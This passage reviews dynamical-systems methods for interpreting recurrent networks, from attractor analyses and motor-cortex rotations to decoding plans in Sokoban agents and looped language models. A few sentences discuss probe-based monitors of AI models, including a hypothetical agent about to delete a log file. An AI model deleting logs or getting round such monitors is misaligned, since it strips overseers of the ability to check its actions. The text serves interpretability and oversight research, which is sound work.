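A linear probe trained on states immediately after an input could identify which unit received it. But the difference the probe relies on has an eigenvalue of 0.5, so it halves at each step and is 97% gone after five. The probe would correctly detect the information, but it wouldn't show that the network will soon lose it.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on networks whose workings nobody had designed. They trained one with 1,000 units to remember three bits. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrived at random times on three input lines, and each of three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its corresponding input line. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits, and sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check whether the network used the saddles, they took one switch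 between two memories and gradually raised the pulse strength from 0 to 1. The network's path came closer to a saddle and finally crossed into the new memory. The remaining two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so a fixed point isn't necessarily part of the mechanism.

The analysis can work even if a network's state never comes near a fixed point. Another of their networks produced a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its input specified. For each frequency, the state circled a fixed point at a distance, and the eigenvalues at that point matched the frequency. Each fixed point existed only while the corresponding input was on. Huginn receives the prompt again at every loop, so its fixed points, if it has any, also depend on the prompt.

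A third network had to report the average of its last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that contained only two exact fixed points. A search for exact fixed points alone would have missed most of the memory.

### A running total of sentiment

These tasks were simple by design, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would work on harder ones. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to ordinary language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews to judge whether each review was positive or negative. They could read every word of the input, but the activity of individual units still looked inscrutable.

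The main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in its hidden states. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. The curve ran in the same direction as the output weights, so moving along it changed the network's prediction.

The Jacobian gave the length of the memory. An eigenvalue converts into a time constant, the number of tokens over which a displacement shrinks to 37% of its size:

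$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

$\tau$ was about 1,000 tokens along the slowest direction, about 100 along the next two, and shorter along the rest. The average review has about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the opening sentence to the end.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then calculated what each word adds to the memory. A word $x$ pushes the state by $J^{\text{inp}} x$, where $J^{\text{inp}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the input, but most of that push fades. The lasting part is

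$$r_1 \left( \ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x \right)$$

The vector $r_1$ is the slow direction, and the number in brackets is how far the word finally moves the state along it. This number had one sign for words such as "amazing" and the opposite sign for words such as "horrible", and it was close to zero for neutral words. The pattern held at fixed points all along the line. The network was mostly keeping a running count of positive and negative words, much as the two-unit network keeps a running total.

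The dynamics showed that the LSTM carries roughly one number through a review, but identifying that number as sentiment required the output weights and a separate classifier that had sorted words into positive and negative. This suggests that researchers studying a latent reasoning model could first find the directions that persist from one step to the next, then vary the questions to see what moves the state along them, whereas a probe starts with a variable chosen in advance.

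Counting words explains most of what these networks do, but probably not all of it. On Yelp reviews, a simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gap came from phrases such as "not bad". On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier beat all four networks. Their linear approximation of the networks was off by about 10% at each step. These errors built up over a review, and a linearised LSTM classified much worse than the real one. The approximation is therefore good evidence about behaviour near a given state, but weaker evidence about a whole run.

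*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied "not" with an artificial task, in which "extremely" affected only the next word and "not" affected the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with directions that faded within a few steps and carried the effects of the two modifiers. So a direction that fades quickly can still matter if the network uses it before it fades.

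*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that when a network sorts text into $N$ classes, its attractors form a shape with $N - 1$ dimensions: a line for two classes, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. The number of slow directions can therefore be a clue to how many alternatives a network is choosing among.

### Selecting which input to count

Unlike the sentiment networks, which always count the same thing, the monkeys studied by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013) had a task in which the thing to count changes. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the most common colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. Both learned to base their choices on the relevant property and largely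 ignore the other.

The standard explanation was that the brain filters out the irrelevant property before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues analysed 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small groups of neurons. They reduced the activity to 12 principal components and used regression to find directions for motion, colour, context and choice. Motion shifted the activity along the motion direction whether it was relevant or not. Strong irrelevant motion shifted it further than relevant motion of medium strength, though it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice.

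A linear probe would therefore have detected the irrelevant motion. This is an unusually clear example of information that is present in a state but almost unused. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a probe found some concept in a model's hidden states could likewise be triggered by information the model barely uses.

To find out how a network could select an input without blocking it, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on an equivalent task and searched for its fixed points. They found one line attractor for each context. At the fixed points, a motion pulse moved the state along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. After the pulse, the state relaxed back to the line, to a point that depended on the context.

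This sounds odd, but two units can do it. Let a motion pulse be $(1, 1)$ and a colour pulse $(1, -1)$, and suppose the network's Jacobian depends on the context:

$$W_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In both contexts, every state of the form $(c, 0)$ is a fixed point, so the first unit stores the total. Both pulses start by adding 1 to that total.

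| Context | Pulse | State over the next steps | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| motion | motion | (1, 1) → (1.5, 0.5) → (1.75, 0.25) → … | 2 |
| motion | colour | (1, −1) → (0.5, −0.5) → (0.25, −0.25) → … | 0 |
| colour | motion | (1, 1) → (0.5, 0.5) → (0.25, 0.25) → … | 0 |
| colour | colour | (1, −1) → (1.5, −0.5) → (1.75, −0.25) → … | 2 |

The immediate push is the same in all four rows, but whether it lasts depends on the second unit. The lasting change equals $\ell^\top x$, where $\ell$ is a vector that satisfies $\ell^\top W = \ell^\top$. Mante and colleagues call $\ell$ the selection vector. It is $(1, 1)$ in the motion context and $(1, -1)$ in the colour context. In their network, the selection vector aligned with the relevant input and was perpendicular to the irrelevant one. Their network's weights are the same in both contexts, but the context cue shifts the state to a different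 region, where the nonlinear units respond differently, and this changes the Jacobian.

Both inputs have a large component along the line attractor, but only one affects what the network stores. Someone who looked only at the direction of the stored quantity would therefore misinterpret the network.

Whether the monkeys' brains work this way is less certain. The artificial network reproduced the main features of the recordings, but the monkeys' signals for motion and colour, unlike the network's, died away before the dots disappeared. In one monkey, the colour signal looked so much like the signal for a choice that Mante and colleagues could not tell whether early filtering occurred for colour. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later fitted linear dynamical models to the monkeys'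 responses. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed with context did no better than one whose inputs changed subtly with context. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* describes early filtering as still debated, with studies on both sides.

### Dynamics from partial and complete recordings

The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody can write down $F$ for a monkey. Researchers have to infer it from noisy spikes in a small sample of cells, and Mante and colleagues recorded most of their cells in separate sessions. In 2016, Sussillo, Jozefowicz and colleagues introduced one method for inferring such dynamics, LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems). It trains an artificial recurrent network to reproduce the recorded spikes. LFADS infers a starting state for each trial and uses the network's smooth activity to estimate the firing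 rates behind the spikes. The resulting dynamics fit the recordings, but other dynamics might fit them equally well.

An AI model with known weights needs much less of this. Its $F$ is available as code. Researchers can start it from any state, including states it would never reach, and calculate the Jacobian exactly. For the two-unit accumulator, recordings made long after any input would contain only states near the line, and no statistical method could recover the 0.5 from them. With the weights in hand, it takes one multiplication. (Jacobians have other uses in language models: a readout called the Jacobian lens uses them to turn hidden states into words.)

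Size is the more serious obstacle. Huginn holds 5,280 numbers for each token, and attention lets the positions influence one another, so the full state for a 100-token prompt has 528,000 numbers. Its Jacobian would have about 280 billion entries. But software can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without writing out the matrix, and doing this repeatedly is enough to estimate the largest eigenvalues.

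Continuous thoughts raise a different problem, because it isn't obvious what the state is. A model such as Coconut feeds the last thought back in, but its attention layers also read the question and all earlier thoughts. Two runs could therefore reach the same thought and continue differently. To treat such a model as a dynamical system, a researcher has to include in the state everything that attention can still read, which grows with each thought.

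### Rotations in motor cortex

When researchers don't have $F$, they often look for a simple pattern in how the state moves. The best-known example is *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012). Many neuroscientists had assumed that cells in the motor cortex represent features of a movement, such as its direction or speed, but they disagreed about which. Churchland and colleagues asked instead whether the cells work together to generate movement, starting from a state that the monkey sets up while it prepares to reach.

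They analysed nine data sets from four monkeys, with between 27 and 108 kinds of reach in each. After reducing the activity to six principal components, they fitted a linear rule for the state's velocity $\dot{x}$:

$$\dot{x} = M x, \qquad M^\top = -M$$

The condition on $M$ permits only rotation. In two dimensions it forces the form

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

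so a state at $(1, 0)$ has velocity $(0, \omega)$, at right angles to its position, and goes round in a circle. The method, jPCA, then picks out the plane with the strongest rotation.

In the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, including reaches in opposite directions. The plane of rotation accounted for 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together. A rule that allowed only rotation fitted almost as well as the best unrestricted rule.

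Several comparisons make it unlikely that the rotations merely reflect the arm's movement. Neither simulated neurons that responded to the hand's velocity nor recordings from the monkeys' muscles showed consistent rotation. Faster reaches involved larger rotations, rather than the faster ones one would expect if the activity simply tracked the movement.

Still, a search through many neurons for a plane with rotation may find one by chance. Firing rates change smoothly over time, neurons are correlated with one another, and similar reaches produce similar activity. These properties restrict how the state can move, and might alone produce something that looks like rotation. Churchland and colleagues ran controls with shuffled data, but shuffling can destroy the smoothness and the correlations along with the rotation, which makes the comparison too easy to pass.

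Elsayed and Cunningham developed a stricter test in 2017, which *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains and applies to data from people with paralysis. The researcher generates surrogate data sets that match the real one in means and in correlations across time, neurons and conditions, but are otherwise random, then runs the same analysis on the real data and every surrogate. If rotation fits the real recordings better than it fits 990 of 1,000 surrogates, simple correlations are a poor explanation for it. If rotation fits the real recordings about as well as it fits a typical surrogate, the correlations are enough to explain it. Elsayed and Cunningham found more dynamical structure in recordings made during reaching than in the surrogates.

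Passing this test doesn't show what causes the pattern. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* argues that rotations appear whenever neurons peak in the same order in every condition. For example, if three neurons fire one after another, the state moves towards the first axis, then the second, then the third, and from a suitable angle that path is an arc. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, trained a network to make context-dependent decisions and found both sequences and rotations in it. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes the rotations to waves of activity that pass through the tissue.

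The circuit that produces a rotation could also extend beyond the motor cortex, running through the arm and back. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found rotations in both motor and somatosensory cortex when monkeys corrected the position of an arm that a machine had pushed. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* found that rotations are weak or absent when monkeys grasp an object, so they aren't a general feature of how the motor cortex works.

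Researchers who study looped models should expect the same problem. A state that changes gradually from loop to loop, in a similar way for every question, will often trace an arc in some plane. Before treating the arc as evidence of a mechanism, researchers can check how much of it also appears in surrogate data with the same correlations across loops, dimensions and questions. The better check, which brain researchers can rarely make, is to push the state off the arc and see whether the model's own update brings it back.

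### Comparing two systems by how they move

*Beyond geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules that take each state to the next. Representational similarity analysis, by contrast, doesn't use the order of the states.

It starts by joining each recorded state to several earlier ones, giving a longer vector $z_t$. The extra history helps to make up for variables that the recording missed. It also helps a linear rule to approximate nonlinear dynamics, which often look closer to linear in a larger space. The method then fits a matrix $A$ that predicts each vector from the one before, $z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$, and does the same for the other system to get $B$. Finally it looks for the change of coordinates that makes the two matrices most alike:

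$$d(A, B) = \min_{C} \lVert A - C B C^\top \rVert_F$$

The matrix $C$ can be any rotation or reflection, and the subscript $F$ means that the distance is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The comparison has to allow for these changes of coordinates because two networks can perform the same computation with their units in a different order or their states rotated.

Take two systems whose states always lie at the four points $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. One turns the state by 90 degrees at each step and visits all four points in order. The other flips the state to the opposite point and back again. If we pool the states from runs that start at every point, both systems give the same four points equally often. PCA, persistent homology and a table of distances between the points would all find them identical. Their matrices are

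$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing coordinates does not alter $B$, so the distance is the size of $A - B$, which is 2. DSA therefore distinguishes a four-step cycle from a two-step cycle, even though the states are the same.

Comparing dynamics could help where the steps of a computation have no names. A researcher could train one small network to accumulate a total and another to switch between stored memories, then compare a latent reasoning model with each. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) reports that the method can detect recurrent networks building their dynamics from simpler parts. Researchers could also compare a model's dynamics before and after further training to find out whether a monitor built on the old dynamics is likely to need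 rebuilding.

Allowing changes of coordinates can hide differences between systems, however. A reflection turns clockwise rotation into anticlockwise rotation, so a system that cycles through three evenly spaced states in one order has a distance of zero from one that cycles through them in reverse. The measured distance also depends on which maps are permitted. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes comparisons based on conjugacy, the existence of a reversible map that carries every step of one system onto a step of the other.

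The distance can also be low when a network responds to different inputs in different contexts. In the two-unit network for dots, reversing the sign of the second unit turns $W_{\text{motion}}$ into $W_{\text{colour}}$, so the distance between them is zero, even though the first accumulates motion and discards colour while the second does the opposite. The reversal also turns a motion pulse, $(1, 1)$, into a colour pulse, $(1, -1)$. To detect the difference, a researcher has to require that the change of coordinates match the inputs as well as the states.

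## Has a network that plans in its hidden state been decoded?

Many of the recurrent networks that researchers have explained track only a few quantities, such as a running total of positive and negative words, but a network that plans has to work out a series of moves before it makes the first one. Researchers have traced planning most fully in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. These networks don't read or write text, but researchers can now read much of their plans from their hidden states and explain a good deal of how the plans form.

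### A hidden state shaped like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the architecture in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They wanted a network that could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure, so they used general-purpose parts.

The hidden state is a grid that matches the board. In the version that later studies concentrate on, each of three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates the numbers at a square from those at the square itself and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere, and also receives a summary of the whole board. The network runs through the three layers three times before each move:

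$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f(i_t,\, s_{t,n-1}) \quad \text{for } n = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $i_t$ encodes the board at move $t$, and $s_{t,n}$ is the state after loop $n$. Like Huginn, the network receives its input again at every loop. A small output network turns the final state into a move. Training rewards the network for putting boxes on targets and finishing the puzzle, and penalizes it slightly for every move.

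The network solves more puzzles when it runs extra loops before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) held the player still for six steps at the start of each puzzle, which gave the network 18 additional loops. Its success rate rose by 4.7%. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built puzzles with a tempting first push that would seal off a corridor containing another box and target. To solve at least half of them, the network needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the network searches along the corridor, but behaviour alone can't show what it computes while the player stands still.

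### Reading the planned moves

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction from which the player will next enter it. Either value is "never" if that event doesn't happen in the rest of the game. The researchers can label the squares automatically by letting the game finish and recording what happened.

They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe for one square saw only that square's 32 numbers in one layer. Most squares have the label "never", which would make plain accuracy look too good, so the table gives F1 scores for the four directions. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

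| What the probe saw | Box pushes | Player's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Picture of the board, one square | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
| Hidden state, 3 × 3 squares | 0.93–0.94 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Picture of the board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |

The hidden-state scores come from the second layer. Adding the neighbouring squares to the hidden-state probes' input helped only a little, so the network stores most of its plan for each square at that square.

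Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions form routes from boxes to targets. In 1,000 games where the player had to wait five steps, the predictions improved over the 15 extra loops. In individual puzzles, the arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once, and a route that turned out to be blocked was replaced by another. The network doesn't always switch to a better route, though. Bush and colleagues show five puzzles in which they opened one by removing a wall during play, and in two of them the planned route didn't change.

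### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues added vectors from a probe to the network's state at chosen squares. Each test puzzle had a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. They used 200 puzzles of each type, made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs.

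Redirecting the player worked in 90–99% of puzzles, depending on the layer, and redirecting a box worked in 56–81%. Random vectors of similar size redirected the player in 28–34% of puzzles and a box in 4–32%, so some of the successes may have come from merely disturbing the network. Disturbance can't explain much of the result for boxes in the third layer, where the intended edits worked in 81% of puzzles and random vectors in 4%. In another set of 200 puzzles that the network failed without extra time, similar edits let it find solutions. This is stronger evidence, because disturbing a network can easily make it take a worse route but rarely makes it solve a puzzle it had failed.

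Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they used standard difficult puzzles instead of handmade ones and tried to change single decisions. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86% and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the state to represent a different push made the network take that action in 49% of about 24,000 cases. The edits often failed when the new push would have obviously ruined the puzzle. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

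Other probes predicted well, but edits based on them usually failed. The probe for the player's moves had an F1 score of 72%, but edits using it worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% on the more generous count. A probe for which box the player would push next had an F1 score of 74%, and its edits worked in 5.5% of cases. Later work on the same network suggests that the probe for the player's moves was partly at fault, so the low success rate may not mean that the network stores the player's route but hardly uses it.

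### Walking in circles

The probes also helped explain why the player sometimes walks in a circle early in a puzzle, returning to where it started without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty puzzles and concluded that most give the network time to plan.

On hard puzzles, the box plan had an F1 score of 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in games without one. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of puzzles. They also retrained the network with a lower-penalty "do nothing" move, which it used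 in place of many of the cycles. An observer could therefore notice the extra computation without reading any hidden states, but couldn't tell what the network was working out.

### How the plan grows

A probe combines all the numbers at a square, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked at them one at a time in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The three layers hold 96 numbers per square, and each number's values across the board form a map called a channel. The researchers inspected every channel and found labels for 75. Twenty channels show where boxes will be pushed in a given direction, ten show where the player will move, and 29 combine several directions. Most of the remaining labelled channels mark targets or hold the next move. The maps were often shifted by a square or two, and the researchers had to correct for this before the labels fitted.

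Some channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, because the later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

The weights between channels explain how a route forms. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 7, so the player must push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. In an idealised version of the network, the weights that read the board mark the two ends, and each update extends both by one square:

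| Updates | Squares marked "push right" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Weaker weights pass activity to channels for other directions, which lets a route turn a corner when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative activity, and the weights that extend a route also carry this activity back along it, erasing the last few steps so that an alternative can replace them. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

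Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by wiping and editing channels. Wiping the stored values of the 59 channels that hold routes cut the solve rate by 58%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41%. Edits to the box channels changed the next action in 86% of cases. Edits to the player's channels did so in 53%, compared with 21% for the earlier probe. The probes had put weight on channels that only correlated with the plan, and the test didn't take into account that the player's own route matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a variable. A successful edit can also show less than it seems to. Edits to the channels for the next move worked at least 99% of the time, but those channels hold a decision the network has already made.

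The researchers also tested the mechanism itself. When they cut the connections between the "push down" and "push right" channels in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. In puzzles where negative activity had erased part of a route, making that activity positive prevented the erasure in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones.

Perhaps the most convincing test used the account to improve the network. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded before their ends met. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 increased the maximum width of zigzag puzzles the network could solve from 15 to 25 squares. A badly mistaken account would be unlikely to lead to the right weights.

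The account also showed that the network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's ends meet sooner, not because the network compares lengths. From behaviour alone, the preference looks like a response to the penalty for each step. When the researchers started the network with two partly completed routes in its hidden state, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares missing, it chose the longer one.

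The decoding is incomplete, however. Twenty-one channels have no label, and nobody can yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why tiny and apparently irrelevant changes to a puzzle sometimes change its plan. The main features, the route channels and extension weights, were similar in four more networks trained from different random starting points. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search by comparing several plans. The 2025 study casts doubt on that conclusion because it found competition between routes, though such competition isn't the same as scoring each complete plan separately.

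### What took the place of words

The researchers could name these features without text because each group of numbers belongs to a square on the board, and because they could check later in the game whether a predicted move took place. They still had to guess which facts about a square to look for.

Bush and colleagues also tested a more obvious guess, that the network stores a list of its upcoming moves in order. Probes for these moves were given the whole board and had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but they did only slightly better than probes given just the picture. A researcher who tested only this idea could have concluded that the network had no plan. The variable that had worked for the player in Sokoban failed in a simplified version of Pac-Man. After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues found that probes could predict the Pac-Man player's moves over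 the next 16 steps, but the researchers couldn't tell whether each square stored the direction of movement or only whether the player would pass.

Without the right variables, the probes would fail, and so would the edits, which reuse the probes' vectors. Researchers would also be unable to score a plan as it improved. They could still discover that extra loops help, that the player paces, and that wiping certain channels ruins performance. They could also see from the weights that activity spreads from square to square, but not that it represents a box's route. If they displayed the channels as maps, they might well recognise a trail leading from a box to a target, but only after working out that the hidden state has the layout of the board.

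### A task with known steps

A looped transformer has no such layout, but its task can supply the intermediate steps. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped models to follow a path through 16 numbered nodes. Each prompt lists the links of one closed cycle in shuffled order, then gives a starting node $s$ and a number of hops $H$. If $\pi$ is the rule that takes each node to the next, the correct intermediate nodes and the answer are

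$$z_h = \pi^h(s) \ \text{ for } h = 1, \dots, H-1, \qquad \text{answer} = \pi^H(s)$$

For example, four hops from node 3 might pass through 11, 6 and 2 and end at 9. The model writes only the 9.

The main model is looped, applying the same block of four layers eight times. Its matched control is an ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers and about eight times as many parameters. With the same training settings, the looped model learned the task from all five random starting points, while the control learned it from none. At a lower learning rate, the control succeeded in four of five runs, so it could represent a solution but had more trouble learning one.

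Sesodia and colleagues trained probes for every node on the path, using the state just before the answer. They counted a node as readable if its probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In one run of the looped model with four hops, the three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable after layers 8, 11, 15 and 16. The control trained at the lower rate gave the same answers, but its intermediate nodes and answer all became readable near the end, at layers 26 to 30 in a typical run.

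A loop doesn't always correspond to one step. On eight-hop questions, models with 16 loops made about one hop per loop in two of the three runs examined, while models with four loops made several per loop. The probes could also distinguish between two correct methods. On a 16-node cycle, twelve hops forwards end at the same node as four hops backwards. On twelve-hop questions, the probes found all twelve nodes on the forward route but not the three intermediate nodes on the backward route.

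The logit lens results were similar in one run of the eight-loop model. After loop $t$, the output layer favoured the node $t$ hops along. Probes could still find a node about two loops after the model had moved past it, even though the output layer by then gave it almost no probability. In the other runs, the logit lens showed only the final answer.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model relied on what the probes found. They took two questions about the same cycle with different starting nodes, copied the state at the answer position from one question's computation into the other's, and let the remaining loops finish. In two of three runs, copying the state after the second loop or later made the model give the answer to the question it came from every time. In the third, this happened only from the sixth loop on. The model clearly depends on these states, but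 the test doesn't show that they hold the current node. A state that held the other question's starting node or its final answer could have had the same effect.

A second, more specific patch used two questions with the same starting node but different cycles. If the transplanted state encodes only the current node, say node 6, the model should continue from node 6 along the links in its own prompt. It did so in at most 19% of cases in one run and at most 6%, about the rate expected from guessing, in the other four. The state may contain more about the route than the current node, or combining it with a different prompt may have disrupted the model's normal computation. Researchers can therefore read the steps, and the state that contains them matters, but how one step produces the next is still unknown. The Sokoban researchers learned more about this because they could trace the computation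 through the weights.

One of the 16-loop models shows that probes can fail to reveal how a model reaches its answers. It answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, but linear probes never recovered hops 2 to 7. It had the same design and training task as models whose steps were readable, and differed only in its random starting point. It may have stored the nodes in a form that linear probes miss, or it may have used another method.

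### How far this carries over to language

Both cases show that researchers can recover reasoning from hidden states in some detail when they know what to look for. In open-ended language tasks, they seldom do. A question about a contract or a medical case may have many sound routes to an answer, so researchers can't list the correct intermediate states in advance, and they have no board to match the parts of the hidden state to. The networks were also tiny, with about 1.3 million parameters for Sokoban and 3.2 million for the main path-following model.

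Another advantage of the path-following task was that its training included questions of every length from 1 to 15 hops, so each intermediate node was also the answer to a shorter question the model had trained on. This may have led the model to keep intermediate results in a form close to its output. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that the same sequence would form without this kind of training, and looped models trained on general text learn under very different conditions.

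Using future actions as labels should carry over better. When a language model works as an agent, its logs record which files it opens, which commands it runs and what it sends. A researcher could train probes to predict these actions from much earlier hidden states, then edit the states to see whether the actions change. A monitor could use such a probe to warn that a model was about to delete a log file. But the probe would need examples of the action in its training data, and probes that work on one training run can fail on the next, as happened with the unreadable 16-loop model.

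## Do looped language models settle as they reason?

Researchers can measure whether a looped language model's hidden state stops changing from loop to loop, even without knowing which intermediate results to look for. The model's prediction is guaranteed to stay fixed only if the state stops changing completely. Even then, the answer may be wrong or the reasoning may be missing necessary steps.

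### A cycle within the loop

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 grade-school maths problems and measured how far each state was from the state in the last loop. Three models settled quickly: Huginn; Parcae, whose design limits how strongly it carries its state forward; and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to loop. Ouro-1.4B, the smaller of two Ouro models, kept drifting.

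Blayney and colleagues prove that if the state at the end of the repeated block reaches a fixed point, so does the state after every layer inside it. Suppose the block has two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and $x^*$ is the fixed point at its end. Write $y^*$ for the state after the first layer:

$$B_2(B_1(x^*)) = x^*, \qquad y^* = B_1(x^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad B_1(B_2(y^*)) = y^*$$

The two fixed points can differ. If $B_1(x) = x/2 + 4$ and $B_2(x) = x - 2$, a state that starts at 0 goes to 4, 2, 5, 3, 5.5, 3.5, ..., approaching 6 after the first layer and 4 after the second. Someone who plotted the state only at the end of each loop would see it settle at 4, but plotting it after every layer would show an endless cycle between 6 and 4. They could mistake that cycle for ongoing computation, although every loop repeats the one before.

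Attention settles along with the states. If $P_k$ is a layer's attention pattern in loop $k$ and $X_k$ holds the states it reads, then

$$\lVert P_k - P_{k-1} \rVert \le C\, \lVert X_k - X_{k-1} \rVert$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the layer's weights and the size of the states. In the converted Llama, some layers spread their attention over many positions and others concentrate it on a few, and each layer keeps its own pattern from loop to loop. Ouro's attention is also similar across the first eight loops, but it changes in later ones, far beyond the four loops of its training.

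Some tokens never reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues noticed that Huginn's states for some tokens circle indefinitely or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this in only about 0.02% of tokens on maths problems. The share rose to 0.14% when they added the long persona description that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of circling states. These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but the behaviour was rare with every threshold they tried.

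Tokens also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a Huginn token as converged once every further loop changes its state by less than 2%. A token's position in the text barely predicts when this happens (correlation 0.14), and a later token can converge before an earlier one. One token may therefore have converged by loop 10 while the next is still changing, which is a reason not to average states across tokens by loop number.

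### Why some loops settle

Whether a looped model settles depends largely on whether it receives the prompt again at every loop. Blayney and colleagues compared untrained 12-layer models with different arrangements of normalisation, the steps that rescale a state. Most were stable when they received the prompt at every loop, but none were when they received it only once. Ouro's arrangement was unstable in both cases.

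A one-number example shows why. Let $e$ stand for the prompt and compare two rules:

$$s_{k+1} = 0.5\, s_k + e, \qquad s_{k+1} = 0.5\, s_k$$

The first rule leads to $2e$ from any starting state, so the result depends only on the prompt. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) gives this as the reason for starting from random noise and supplying the input at every loop. The second rule leads to 0 for every prompt. If a model like Ouro always converged to a single state, it would lose the information in the prompt. It can settle without losing this information only if it has many fixed points, as the sentiment networks had along their line attractor.

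Blayney and colleagues make a similar argument for larger states by separating the linear part of the update, $A x_k$, from the rest. A disturbance fades under the linear part if the spectral radius of $A$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The radius is 1 when the prompt enters only once, and 0.48 in the trained Llama conversion. The argument leaves out the nonlinear part and doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale their states.

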